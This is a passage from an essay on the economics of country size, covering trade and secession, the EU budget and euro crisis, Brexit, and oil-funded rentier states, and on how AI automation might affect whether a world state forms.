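Alesina and Spolaore (2000), in *Conflict, Defense Spending and the Number of Nations*, did the same for war. When people from different countries meet in their model, there is a probability p of a conflict over resources worth e to each of them, and the country that has spent more on defence gets the larger share. With majority votes on borders, the number of countries is the whole number closest to

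√((a − p·e)/2k)

in the symbols used here. With a = 100 and k = 1, a world without conflict has seven countries, and one in which p·e is 92 has two. Danger favours large countries because their people meet fewer foreigners and share the cost of an army among more taxpayers.

A single world state spends nothing on defence in Alesina and Spolaore's model, because they assume that people in the same country never fight each other. That is a generous assumption for a state that contains everybody. Without it, a world state would need some of the money it saved on armies to prevent or suppress civil wars.

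### When prosperity depends less on the state

Under reading A of welfare decoupling, people's prosperity depends less on their own state. They should therefore mind less if a larger state absorbs it, but they also gain less from belonging to a large country. In the model, that smaller gain lowers b, which favours more countries.

For example, Catalonia receives money from Spain's other regions when its recession is worse than theirs, and sends them money when it is doing better. Alesina and colleagues count this insurance as a benefit of size, but add that it is valuable only because people can't fully insure themselves in international capital markets. If Catalans held most of their savings in foreign shares, a local recession would hurt them less and they would need Spain less. They would need it even less if their firms could sell to all of Europe whether or not Catalonia stayed in Spain.

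Reading A could also lower a, because people may care less about which state governs them if the state matters less to their lives. Suppose a and b both halve, to 50 and 10.5, while k stays at 1. One state then does exactly as well as two, so reading A could in principle help a world state.

Strong independence movements suggest that people's concern about who governs them does not fall so readily. Quebec, Scotland and Catalonia are all prosperous and have traded freely with their neighbours. Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for independence in 1995, the year after the North American Free Trade Agreement took effect. In 1998 the *Financial Times* observed that the European Union, as a shared market of separate states, lowered the economic cost of independence for small countries such as Scotland. People in these places had less to lose economically from leaving, and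 many still cared a great deal about whose government they lived under.

### Does freer trade lead to more countries?

Spolaore, Alesina and Wacziarg first published the trade version of the model in *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration* (2000), where they also tested two of its predictions. They repeated and extended the tests in 2004.

One prediction is that size helps an economy less when it is open. A test of this prediction used data on up to 113 countries, averaged over each decade from the 1960s to the 1990s. It estimated how growth in income per head depended on population, on openness (imports plus exports as a share of GDP), and on the two multiplied together, controlling for initial income and other common influences on growth. Size and openness were each associated with faster growth, but each mattered less where the other was high. In the main estimates, all three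 effects were statistically significant at the 5% level.

The effect of population size on growth is fairly large, but it shrinks as trade rises. For Argentina, with trade at 15% of GDP, a population ten times larger would go with growth 0.78 percentage points faster per year, which would make people about 26% richer after thirty years. For a country as open as South Korea, the median case, with trade at 54% of GDP, the difference would be 0.33 points. The effect disappears when trade reaches about 82% of GDP, and 26 countries traded more than that.

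Trade may result from growth as well as cause it. Alesina and colleagues therefore repeated the test using only the differences in openness that geography predicts, such as those between islands and landlocked countries. The effects kept the same signs, but some were no longer statistically significant. This is decent evidence that being small is an economic disadvantage when borders are closed to trade, but it doesn't show that anybody redraws borders for that reason.

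They compared the number of countries since 1870 with the average share of trade in GDP. They removed the long-run trend from both, since any two things that rise over time will look related. They also measured trade only in countries whose borders had not changed, because when a country splits, some of its domestic trade becomes foreign trade. The two series still moved closely together. Trade collapsed between the world wars, and few countries became independent between 1920 and 1939, among them Ireland and Iraq. After 1945, trade recovered and the number of countries rose sharply.

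This comparison is limited because it covers one history with only a few large swings, and other things changed at the same times. Alesina and colleagues also acknowledge that causation may run the other way, because small countries have more reason to keep trade free.

The link between expanding trade and a rising number of states looks weaker in earlier periods. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2016), in *Globalization and Political Structure*, count 125 states in 1820 and 54 in 1914, although trade expanded greatly in between. (Other counts differ; Staal (2006), in *Country size and publicly provided goods*, has 62 for 1914.) Their count then rose to 76 by 1949, while trade collapsed. Part of that rise had little to do with tariffs, since it came from the breakup of Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire after their defeat in the First World War.

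Gancia and colleagues explain the reversal by treating globalisation as an increase in the number of goods that people can trade. Borders then do more economic harm because they obstruct more trade. Countries respond at first by growing. Eventually their populations become too diverse, and it becomes better to form an economic union and let the countries shrink. If this is right, globalisation ends in one world market with many small states.

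### Nationalism, conquest and great powers

In the model, borders result from voting or from weighing costs and benefits. Spolaore grants that votes on borders have been rare in history, and that rulers have more often settled borders by force. He reports an estimate that 80% of African borders follow lines of latitude and longitude, because European governments drew them with little knowledge of who lived there. French West Africa, a federation of eight colonies, became eight countries because those were the units France had created, not because anyone had worked out that eight was the best number.

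Colonial empires fit the model only if we drop its assumption that people vote. Alesina and colleagues describe an empire as a way to have a large market without having to accommodate people's different preferences, since the rulers did not give their subjects political rights. This worked until the subjects organised, as they did in India.

Great powers then sped up the end of the empires. In 1956 the United States made Britain and France withdraw from the Suez Canal by refusing to support the pound. In 1960 the Soviet Union put decolonisation on the agenda of the UN General Assembly. The Assembly rejected the Soviet draft but passed one from 43 African and Asian states, by 89 votes to none with nine abstentions. This declared that all colonies had a right to independence. In 1964 African governments agreed to keep the borders they had inherited. Such decisions protected small and weak countries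 that a neighbour might have conquered in an earlier century.

The trade explanation also fits many of the former colonies poorly. Countries such as India and Ghana raised high tariffs after independence, which in the model should have made a large market more valuable to them. Yet Ghana, with about 7 million people, chose both independence and protection. Its leaders wanted to govern themselves and did not treat the size of their market as a reason to stay in an empire. The model can represent this only as a very large value of a, but people's loyalty to a nation does not vary smoothly with distance. Villagers may feel much closer to a distant city in their own country than to the next village across the border.

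Public spending is another difficulty. Staal notes that in 17 industrial countries it rose from about 11% of GDP around 1870 to 46% in 1996. If we treat this as an increase in k, countries should have become larger. Staal resolves this by letting the benefits of government depend on how much it does. When a government does more, people care more about whether it does what they want, and in his model this effect outweighs the savings from sharing the cost.

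Friedman doubts that there are large economies of scale. Alesina and Spolaore tested for them by checking whether larger countries spend a smaller share of their income on government. They do overall, but the difference is not statistically significant for defence, where economies of scale should be clearest. It is significant for schooling, where a country should save little by growing because even a small one has many schools. Friedman adds that the test proves less than it seems to, because people may buy more of something when it gets cheaper. More generally, he complains that the mathematics creates an "illusion of rigor", since the conclusions often depend on arbitrary assumptions.

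That complaint is fair for precise results, such as seven countries instead of five, but the general direction is harder to dismiss. If trade is free and invasion is unlikely, a region that wants to govern itself has less to lose by leaving, whether or not people live along a line.

The region may still be unable to leave. In *What's Happening to the Number and Size of Nations?*, written for E-International Relations in 2015, Alesina and Spolaore predicted that demand for independence would stay high as long as the world remained democratic, peaceful and open, but warned that existing governments would defend existing borders. Two years later, Iraqi Kurdistan and Catalonia held referendums on independence. Iraq sent troops to retake the disputed city of Kirkuk, Spain dissolved the Catalan government, and neither region became a country. The pause since 2011 may therefore reflect the strength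 of existing states more than a loss of interest in leaving them.

### What a single state would require

In the illustrative model, one state does at least as well as two when

a ≤ 8k + 4b

With peace and free trade, b is close to zero, so a has to fall to 8k for a single world state to be efficient. We can estimate roughly how far that is from today's world. If 193 equal countries were the efficient number, a/k would be about 150,000 and would have to fall by a factor of almost 19,000. But countries are far from equal, since China and India hold more than a third of humanity. Taagepera's effective number of states by population was 15 in 1995, which gives an a/k of 900 that would have to fall by a factor of about 110. Neither figure is a forecast, but both are far larger than any fall that better communication has achieved.

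AI could push the number of countries in either direction. Translation would somewhat lower a, as would officials who could adapt each policy to each town. But AI would also make government cheaper, which helps small countries. If k fell from 1 to 0.01 in the example, the best number of countries would rise from five to fifty. If, however, a country needed its own leading AI systems and data centres to be safe, k would rise and small countries would struggle. AI that greatly increased productivity would also raise b, provided that borders still hindered trade. Richer people might be willing to pay more for a government they like, which would raise a.

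Staal's point about public spending suggests that a world government could also lower a by doing very little. People disagree about schools, religion and taxes, and a federal world state could leave these to its members. This is close to Wendt's proposal, in which the common authority controls only the use of force. However, Alesina and colleagues list defence and foreign policy among the things a country can't leave to its regions, and few questions divide people more than when to use force and against whom.

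Federalism may reduce revolts for decades, but it also gives regions parliaments, officials and borders that they can use if they decide to leave. In the 1920s the Bolsheviks drew the borders of five Central Asian republics to follow ethnic lines. According to a study by Castañeda Dower, Markevich and Zhuravskaya that Spolaore describes, these republics had fewer revolts against Moscow than north-eastern Kazakhstan, where the Bolsheviks had made an exception. Seventy years later the Soviet Union broke up along the borders of its republics.

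People's preferences can also change. Spolaore's example is the Low Countries, where religion once decided the borders, while today's disputes in Belgium are about language and money. Governments have often tried to make their citizens more alike through schools and a common language, but this generally takes generations. A superintelligence that was very good at persuasion might do it faster, though it would have to reach people whose own governments wanted to keep them loyal.

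The remaining possibility is a ruler who can disregard what people want. Alesina and colleagues also model a world of self-interested rulers, each of whom must keep a fraction δ of the population content to avoid a revolt. The size of each country is √(2k/(a·δ − 2b)). With a = 100, k = 1 and b = 0, rulers who must satisfy half of their people produce five countries, the efficient number. If they need to satisfy only 2%, the result is a single state. Friedman replies that a dictator may have to keep everyone content, at least enough that no one tries to assassinate him. Setting δ to 1 gives seven countries, the same number as under democracy.

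A ruler with surveillance and loyal machines might have much less to fear from assassins, so δ could become very small without any change in what people want. But the formula describes only which borders would maximize the rulers' combined income. Friedman notes that it assumes territory goes to whichever ruler values it most. The formula does not explain why the other rulers would hand over their countries, or how one ruler could take the rest by force.

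## The European Union: a shared market with separate welfare states

The members of the European Union have given more powers to a common authority without conquest than any other modern states. Six countries founded it as the European Economic Community in 1957, and 27 belong to it now. If states can merge gradually and by consent, we should expect to see it in Europe. The members are democracies, they trade heavily with each other, and no two of them have fought a war while both were members.

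EU members have given up many powers. They share one trade policy, so France can't sign its own trade agreement with India. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can block company mergers and fine firms that fix prices. Twenty-one members use the euro and let the European Central Bank set their interest rates.

National governments kept most taxation, pensions, health care and armies. The EU has committed €199.7 billion for 2027, or 0.99% of its members' gross national income (a measure close to GDP), according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026). Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, puts government spending in the EU at 49.5% of GDP in 2025, so national governments spend about fifty euros for each euro in the EU budget. Security and defence gets €3.1 billion, the smallest of the seven headings in Fox and Lion's *EU agrees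 2027 budget with €3.1 billion for defence* (2026). The members spend well over €300 billion a year on their own forces.

The EU's small budget doesn't by itself stop it from being a state. The United States federal government spent about 3% of GDP in 1900, but it had an army and collected its own taxes. The EU has no army, and its revenue relies heavily on contributions from national governments, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). Every member also has to agree to the long-term budget.

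### How growing trade can lead to smaller countries

The model of country size in the last section had only one level of government. Gancia and colleagues add a second. In the 2022 version of their model, governments regulate markets, for example by enforcing contracts, and provide public services such as schools and welfare. A country on its own does both, while countries in a union share the regulation of markets but keep their own public services. This split makes sense because people everywhere want much the same from contract law but disagree about schools and welfare.

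In the model, borders reduce trade because firms in some industries won't sell abroad unless they trust the courts there, and they expect foreign courts to favour locals. As trade grows, people can avoid this loss by forming larger countries or a union, but a union requires two levels of government to coordinate.

In the symbols of the last section, a measures how much people's wishes differ, k is the fixed cost of a government, s is a country's size, and b is the value of a larger home market. If we count b as trade lost at borders, and write u for each person's share of the cost of running a union, the cost per head is

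without a union: a·s/4 + k/s + b·(1 − s)

with a world union: a·s/4 + k/s + u

The table again uses a = 100 and k = 1, and sets u = 12 as an illustration. With a union, the best number of countries is always five.

| Value of trade lost at borders, b | Best number of countries without a union | Cost per head without a union | Cost per head with a union |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 22 |
| 9 | 4 | 17 | 22 |
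| 16 | 3 | 22 | 22 |
| 21 | 2 | 25 | 22 |

As trade grows, countries merge until only three are left. Once b exceeds 16, a union is cheaper, and five smaller countries inside it replace the three large ones.

A single world state would cost 26 per head in every row, because it has no borders to lose trade at but puts everyone under the same schools and welfare system. Comparing it with the union shows that one state is better only if

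u > (√a/2 − √k)²

which is 16 in the example. The value of trade, b, has dropped out. However much trade grows, it gives people no reason to prefer a common state to a union, since both remove the same borders. A fall in a would give them one. If a fell to 36, the threshold would be 4, and a union that cost 12 would be worse than a single state.

Gancia and colleagues do not predict a world state, because they assume that people's wishes differ too much for one. They instead predict a world union, which need not form all at once. Countries that trade more cheaply with each other form a regional union first and let others in later, which is roughly how the EU grew.

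Gancia and colleagues tested the model on data since 1870, though they call the evidence far from conclusive. Before 1945, countries whose trade had grown quickly in one decade were more likely to gain territory in the next. After 1945 that link disappeared, and members of the world trade bodies (GATT and later the WTO) were more likely than other countries to lose territory. But Britain and France were founding members of GATT and were about to lose their colonies for reasons that had little to do with trade rules.

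The EU supports the first half of the prediction better than the second. Its members got a large market without forming a large state, but none has lost any of its European territory to secession. Scotland came closest in 2014, when Britain was still a member and 45% of Scottish voters chose independence. In the 2016 version of the paper, Gancia and colleagues count 28 independent states in Europe in 1900 and 58 in 2000, but many of the newest came out of the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia, which were never in the EU.

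### Who pays

The 2016 version puts redistribution and the size of the welfare system among the matters on which places differ, so in the model countries keep control of them. The model leaves out a simpler reason, which is that voters in richer countries expect they would have to pay for a shared system.

They are right to expect it. Suppose a European state collected 46.4% of everyone's income, which is roughly what governments in the EU take now on Eurostat's figures, and spent the same amount on each person. A country with an income per head 20% above the average would hand nearly 8% of its income to the others. Germany's net contribution to the EU budget is currently less than half a percent of its income. (Net contributions compare what a country pays in with what it gets back. The Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, leaves out administrative costs and aid to countries outside the EU.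 Gains from trade don't appear in the figure at all, so a net payer may still profit from membership.)

The same calculation for the whole world gives much larger losses for rich countries. Income per head in the United States is about six times the world average, so Americans would hand over almost 40% of their income. A world state that controlled only the use of force would not have to redistribute income, but if it were democratic, most of its voters would stand to gain from redistribution.

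The euro crisis showed how members behave when one of them needs money. In 2009 a new Greek government admitted that its deficit was far larger than its predecessor had reported, and within months Greece could no longer afford to borrow. EU law forbids members to take on each other's debts, so the other euro countries offered loans instead. Together with the International Monetary Fund, they lent Greece almost €290 billion over the following years. In return, Greece had to cut spending and raise taxes, and its economy shrank by about a quarter.

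Even loans were hard to get through national parliaments. Slovakia's government fell in October 2011 over a vote to enlarge the rescue fund. Slovaks were poorer on average than the Greeks whose debts they were helping to guarantee, so the rich aren't the only people who object to paying.

In July 2012 Mario Draghi, president of the European Central Bank, calmed the crisis by promising to do whatever was needed to preserve the euro. Borrowing costs fell in Italy and Spain before the bank had bought any bonds under the programme that followed. No parliament had to vote on the promise, because the member states had already given the bank control of monetary policy.

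In 2020, during the pandemic, EU leaders went further and agreed to borrow €750 billion together and to give more than half of it as grants, with the largest shares going to Italy and Spain. This was in a sense a step towards a common state, but it was easier to agree on because nobody could blame Italians for a virus in the way that many Germans had blamed Greeks for their debts. The leaders also put off the question of who would pay, since repayment was not due to begin until 2028.

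That question has come back in the negotiations over the EU's next budget. EPRS reports that the Commission has proposed €1.76 trillion for 2028 to 2034, including €149.3 billion to repay the 2020 debt. The total is little more than 1% of the member states' combined income. The European Parliament wants 10% more. Germany and five other governments want to cut several hundred billion euros, according to the headline and summary of The Irish Times' *Germany and ‘frugal’ allies signal budget compromise but reject further EU borrowing* (2026). Euronews' *EU budget summit collapses as row over money exposes strategy clash* (2026) reports that the leaders met in late November 2026 to settle the matter and failed.

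Joint borrowing has not stopped, however. A week before the summit, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, proposed a €45 billion loan to Ukraine on the same basis, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen proposes €45bn loan to Ukraine backed by joint debt* (2026). Governments that resist sharing money with each other seem more willing to borrow together to counter Russia. That is encouraging for European integration, but much less so for a world state, which would have no outside enemy to unite its members.

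### Brexit

Members also gain unequally from the market itself. Gancia, Ponzetto and Ventura (2020) argue in *A theory of economic unions* that small and poor countries gain most from access to a large market, and that within each country some workers lose when imports compete with what they make. If members are alike, everyone gains and support rises as the union grows, but support can fall if members differ. Opinion surveys fit this fairly well. People in large, rich countries tend to have a worse image of the EU, as do people in countries where more workers face strong competition from other members.

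Britain was large and rich, and it sold about half of its exports to the rest of the EU, compared with almost 80% for Belgium. In June 2016 it voted to leave, by 52% to 48%. Leave campaigners had toured the country in a bus whose slogan put the cost of membership at £350 million a week and suggested spending the money on the health service. The figure left out Britain's rebate and EU spending in Britain, but the slogan made the vote look like a choice between funding the EU and funding British hospitals.

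Money was probably not the main reason Britain voted to leave, though. Lord Ashcroft, a Conservative peer who commissions opinion polls, surveyed more than 12,000 people after they had voted. Nearly half of those who chose to leave said their main reason was the principle that decisions about Britain should be taken in Britain. They might well have voted the same way if membership had been free.

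Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the government's official forecaster, assumed that year that leaving would eventually make productivity about 4% lower than if Britain had stayed. Nobody used force to stop Britain, and it could leave because it still had its own army, currency and tax system. Greece had a much harder choice in July 2015. Its voters rejected the lenders' terms by 61% to 39%, but leaving the euro would have meant creating a new currency during a banking crisis, and the government accepted similar terms eight days later.

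The right to leave probably made joining the EU easier. A government that regrets membership can get most of its powers back, so it risks less by handing them over. A world state could promise its members the same right, but they would have no way to enforce that promise once it had sole control of force. States' willingness to join the EU is therefore weak evidence that they would agree to join a world state they could not leave.

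### Would merger be easier if national budgets mattered less?

An optimist could take this as support for the argument from welfare. If voters reject a common state because they would have to pay for other people's pensions and hospitals, they should object less once nobody's prosperity depends on a national budget, and states could then merge.

The EU's record supports part of this. Integration went furthest in trade and competition law, where governments did not have to send each other much money, and repeatedly stalled over budgets and debts. If integration no longer required these transfers, one obstacle to it would disappear.

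But willingness to pay depends heavily on who gets the money. In the 1990s West Germans transferred roughly 4% of their country's output every year to the former East Germany, about ten times the share of national income that Germany pays the EU, net. They complained about the income tax surcharge but paid it. West Germans saw East Germans, but not Greeks, as part of their own nation. The quarrel over transfers is thus partly a result of separate identities, which would remain even if the transfers ended.

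EU countries have also kept separate armies. In 1952 the six countries that later founded the European Economic Community signed a treaty to create a common army. The treaty did not require them to share pensions or hospitals, but the French parliament still rejected it in 1954, largely because many deputies would not give up the French army or accept German soldiers again so soon after the war. Seventy years later, EU countries still decide separately whether to send their soldiers to fight.

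Language is perhaps a smaller obstacle. Switzerland has four national languages and a single army, and machine translation now makes it easy to follow a debate in another country. Trust is harder to build. Greece's hidden deficit made lenders suspect that other governments were hiding things too. Better checking of accounts could ease that suspicion, but it would not reassure a minority that fears being outvoted.

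If people depended less on national budgets, they would also have less need for a larger state, as in the country-size model. A union can keep markets open without such a state. Norway takes part in the EU's single market without even belonging to the union, which its voters rejected joining in 1972 and again in 1994.

The quarrel over money might also continue. If incomes came mainly from companies, or one day from automated production, governments would argue about who could tax them. In 2016 the European Commission ordered Ireland to collect up to €13 billion in unpaid tax from Apple. Ireland, which had grown rich partly by attracting such companies, fought the order in court for eight years and lost.

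## Oil-funded states and a fully automated economy

On reading B of welfare decoupling, a state's income and power depend less on its citizens. Countries funded by oil come closest to this today. Political scientists call them rentier states because much of their income is rent, which here means payment far above the cost of production. In Hazem Beblawi's 1987 definition, foreigners pay the rent, the government receives it directly, and only a few people help to produce it.

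An oilfield that employs a few thousand people can pay for a whole government, and automated factories might one day do the same. The history of oil states is therefore probably the best evidence of how rulers behave when they don't need most of their subjects.

### How oil changes the bargain

Kings in early modern England and France who wanted more taxes had to bargain with taxpayers, who wanted a say in government. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, explains how oil could remove the need for this bargain. A government with enough oil can tax people lightly or not at all, so fewer people ask how it spends its money. It can spend some of the oil income on jobs and subsidies for possible opponents, and some on police. An oil economy can also grow without the social changes, such as better education, that have helped to produce democracy elsewhere.

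Ross tested the argument with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997, scoring each government from 0 (least democratic) to 10. He compared the scores with oil exports five years earlier, allowing for income, religion, past democracy and membership of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries. Each percentage point of GDP that came from oil exports was associated with a score about 0.035 lower. For Kuwait or Nigeria, where oil exports were about 45% of GDP in the 1990s, that is a difference of roughly 1.5 points. Other minerals had a similar effect, but food and other crops did not. This fits the rentier explanation, because farming employs many people and most of its income goes to them.

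Taxes seem to be only part of the mechanism. Governments that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits and sales were more democratic, but allowing for this reduced the estimated effect of oil by only 17%. Ross (2013), in *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, describes a field experiment by Paler in the Indonesian district of Blora that gives some support to the role of taxes. A treatment involving taxation made people monitor their officials more closely, while one involving a windfall did not.

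By 2013 there was strong evidence that oil helps dictatorships stay in power. No country with a high income from oil and gas had successfully become democratic since 1960, and an analysis that pooled 29 studies found that oil had a robust negative effect on democracy. Oil's effect on existing democracies is much less clear, and some studies find that it makes them more stable. If AI income works like oil income, it may do more to keep China's government in power than to turn the United States into a dictatorship.

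However, oil and dictatorship could go together for other reasons. In Ross's 2001 data, the effect of oil was no longer statistically significant once he compared each country only with itself at other times. Haber and Menaldo did the same with data going back to 1800 and found that the link disappeared or even reversed. Andersen and Ross replied that foreign companies took most of the profits until governments nationalised their oil in the 1970s. When they let the effect of oil differ before and after 1980, the link reappeared.

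That reply is plausible. Oil helped rulers only once they controlled the profits, and today the profits from AI go mostly to private companies. A government would have to tax those companies heavily, or take them over, before AI could replace its citizens as a source of income.

### Norway, Oman and Equatorial Guinea

Norway is the usual counterexample. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), raw materials made up 62% of its exports in 2010, compared with 50% for Russia, yet Norway is one of the most democratic countries in the world. It had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. This fits Ross's 2001 results, in which a new oilfield harms democracy most in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people, an oilfield worth $10 billion a year lowers the predicted democracy score by 0.93 if income per head is $800, but by only 0.16 if it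 is $8,000.

Treisman, in *Oil and Democracy in Russia*, argues that even large increases in mineral income have only a minor effect on democracy in countries like Russia that already have an oil industry. Stevens, Lahn and Kooroshy (2015), in *Resource Curse Revisited*, note that critics of the resource curse also cite Botswana, Chile and Malaysia as counterexamples. Botswana is a good one because it has lived largely on diamonds for decades, yet in 2024 its voters peacefully removed the party that had governed since independence. Malaysia is a weaker one, since a single coalition ruled it for its first six decades.

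Norway is weaker evidence about reading B than it seems, because only about 30% of the state's revenue comes from oil. Most of the rest comes from taxes on people and businesses, so the government still needs Norwegians to work. In Saudi Arabia, about 75% of state revenue comes from oil.

Oil rulers have also treated their subjects very differently. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly more than $8,000 per head a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat for decades. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the danger of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion, which gave him a strong reason to win people over. So even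 a ruler who doesn't need people's taxes may need to keep them from rebelling.

### From oil to AI

In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) extend the argument to AI. They think governments and companies invest in people mainly because people bring in taxes and profits, or because people could threaten those in power. AI that can do everybody's work removes the first reason. A government could then fund itself from taxes on a few AI companies and would get no return from schools, hospitals or unemployment pay. Parents might still prefer a human teacher, but the state would have no economic reason to fund the school.

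Drago and Laine expect the curse from AI to be stronger than the one from oil. Oil runs out, so even the Saudi government has a reason to develop the rest of its economy, whereas AI keeps improving. Oil states also need human soldiers and officials, whom AI could replace. With good enough surveillance and cheap armed drones, a sultan facing a rebellion would no longer have to win people over by building clinics.

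Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Gradual Disempowerment* without assuming that anybody sets out to seize power. They argue that elections are only the visible part of what keeps governments responsive, because governments also rely on people to pay taxes, staff offices and courts, and serve in the police and army. Soldiers can refuse an order, as the sailors in Bombay did in 1946. Each government would automate these jobs because machines are cheaper and its rivals are doing the same, and no single step has to look like a loss of freedom.

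Paying everyone an income from AI taxes would help with poverty, but Kulveit and colleagues think it would make the political problem worse, because the state would need very little from people who depended on it for everything. This assumes that AI keeps replacing people. *Why do we need social singularity?*, a critique from August 2026, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption of such accounts. If AI stopped improving when it could do half of all work, governments would still need people for the other half.

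AI could also weaken governments. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) borrow from Acemoglu and Robinson the idea that free societies live in a narrow corridor between a state too weak to keep order and one too strong for society to resist. AGI could push a country out of the corridor in either direction. A government could have AI watch every camera and punish every small offence. American regulators already held software to a stricter standard than people in 2022, when they had Tesla recall a feature that let cars roll slowly through stop signs, which police often let human drivers do. But people and private groups could also use AI to hide money, organise opposition and create more activity than officials could follow.

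Most of the argument for reading B concerns the strong side of the corridor. If governments end up on the weak side, they will struggle to control their own territory, let alone build a world state.

### Votes, laws and shares

Pensions are evidence against the claim that states look after only the people they need. EU countries spend about 12% of GDP on pensions, although few recipients will work again. Pensioners get this money because they vote, the law entitles them to it, and younger people expect to grow old. If everybody stopped working, everybody would be in the pensioners' position, and most voters would have an obvious reason to tax the AI companies.

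Drago and Laine accept part of this, because they think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that votes count partly because a government can't function if most people stop cooperating with it. We can't settle this from the history of oil states, because none of them has been able to automate its army. Established democracies have coped with oil fairly well, so elections may protect people there for some time, but people in dictatorships don't have that protection to begin with.

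Bullock and colleagues add that AI could strengthen democracy, for example by letting millions of people help work out a policy. That would help citizens say what they want, but it wouldn't give them a new way to make a government act on it.

Owning shares in AI companies would give people an income that doesn't depend on their work or on government payments. But property is only as safe as the courts that protect it. In November 2017 the Saudi government locked up some of the world's richest princes and businessmen in the Ritz-Carlton hotel in Riyadh until many of them handed over part of their wealth.

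Some governments do provide well for their citizens without needing them. Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates offer free schooling and health care, and many citizens have well-paid government jobs. In Qatar and the Emirates, though, roughly nine in ten residents are foreigners, who do most of the work and get few of these benefits. These states can afford such generosity partly because so few people qualify. Their example is therefore reassuring for citizens of a small, rich state, but it is a poor model for a world state with eight billion citizens.

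### How far this has gone

AI has not yet made any large country fit reading B. Kulveit and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that labour's share of American GDP had stayed around 60% for over a century. In the future they describe, that share would gradually fall towards zero.

Drago and Laine suggest looking at where governments get their money. Corporate taxes brought in 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. The US federal government still gets more than four-fifths of its revenue from income and payroll taxes on individuals. Its sources of revenue would have to change far more than they have so far before it could ignore what individuals earn.

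### Would rulers who need nobody merge their states?

The Persian Gulf offers a rough test of whether rulers would merge their states if full automation arrived and they needed to satisfy as few people as in the version of Alesina and Spolaore's model that ends in a single state. Gulf rulers have needed little consent for decades.

Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Bahrain, Qatar, Oman and the Emirates are all monarchies with Arabic as their official language and Islam as their state religion. In 1981 they founded the Gulf Cooperation Council. When the Saudi king proposed a full union in 2011, Oman said it would leave the council rather than join. A planned common currency failed after Oman and the Emirates pulled out. From 2017 to 2021 Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and the Emirates closed their borders with Qatar. Merging would have put one ruler in charge and left the other five with less power, and none of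 them needed the money.

The Emirates are the best evidence on the other side. Seven small monarchies formed the federation in 1971 and 1972, as Britain withdrew its protection and left them between Iran and Saudi Arabia. Their constitution lets each emirate keep its own oil, and Abu Dhabi, which has most of it, pays for most of the federal budget. Bahrain and Qatar took part in the talks but chose independence. A world federation could copy the oil rule by letting each member keep its AI income, but it would have no dangerous neighbour to push its members together.

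Sharing the income would be harder. In 2025 Norway's oil fund was worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. Divided among everyone on Earth, it would come to about $200 each, so Norway's citizens would have as much reason as their rulers to refuse a merger. Because the fund belongs to the Norwegian state, the profits from its shares around the world make Norwegians depend on their state more.

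The same quarrel can break up an existing state. Ross's 2013 review finds that oil is more likely to lead to civil war when it lies under the land of a marginalised ethnic group. South Sudan took about three-quarters of Sudan's oil with it when it became independent in 2011. In an automated economy, people in a region with most of the data centres and power stations might also resent paying for everybody else. Very large oil incomes seem to reduce the risk of civil war, though, because the central government can buy off rebels or overpower them. A world government that controlled most AI income might be able to stop regions from leaving in the same way.

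Automation would make the biggest difference to conquest. Britain relied on local people to run India, but a conqueror with automated forces and officials would not need local people to govern, work or pay taxes. On reading B, automation therefore removes an obstacle to a world state, but mainly for someone who means to take other countries by force. It gives rulers another reason to refuse a voluntary merger.

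### Countries without leading AI companies

Automation would also affect reading A, under which people's prosperity depends less on their own state. Most people live in countries whose governments have no leading AI company to tax. Their prosperity would depend on how quickly the technology reached them.

Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) estimates what a delay would cost. (Coefficient Giving is a philanthropic funder.) The estimate uses a model in which either people or machines can do each task in the economy. With K machines, L workers and a fraction f of tasks automated, output is

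Y = (K/f)^f · (L/(1 − f))^(1 − f)

As AI makes machines cheaper, f rises. Growth speeds up because a country can build machines much faster than it can raise workers. Poorer countries follow the same path D years later.

In the central case, the leading economies take 15 years to automate fully and end up growing by 18% a year, and poorer countries are ten years behind. After 25 years, average income in the developing world outside China is about a fifth of what it would have been with no delay. We can check this roughly. If normal growth is 2%, full automation adds 16 percentage points, and once both groups have automated, the delay has cost poorer countries a factor of about

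e^(0.16 × D)

For a delay of ten years (D = 10), this is 5. For five years it would be 2.2, and for twenty years about 25. People in poor countries would still be much richer than they are today, but much poorer than people in the leading countries.

Low wages are one reason for the delay. Suppose a robot costs $50,000 a year to own and run. It saves money if it replaces a worker earning $65,000 in Seattle, but not one earning $2,000 in Lilongwe, Malawi. Poor countries also pay higher interest, have less reliable electricity, and do more of the physical work that AI is likely to automate last. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) derives both the faster growth and the fixed delay in its technical note, from a steady fall in the cost of automation. If that cost halves every three years, a country where machines are a tenth as worthwhile has to wait about ten years.

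The exact figures depend heavily on the assumption of 18% growth. If AI added only half a percentage point to growth, as some economists expect, a ten-year delay would cost poor countries about 5% of their income. The model also assumes that robots can do most physical work. If they can't, poor countries could specialise in that work and sell it to the rest of the world. On the other hand, ten years may be optimistic for the poorest countries, some of which have never caught up with the Industrial Revolution. Britain was about 5 times as rich as Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times as rich now.

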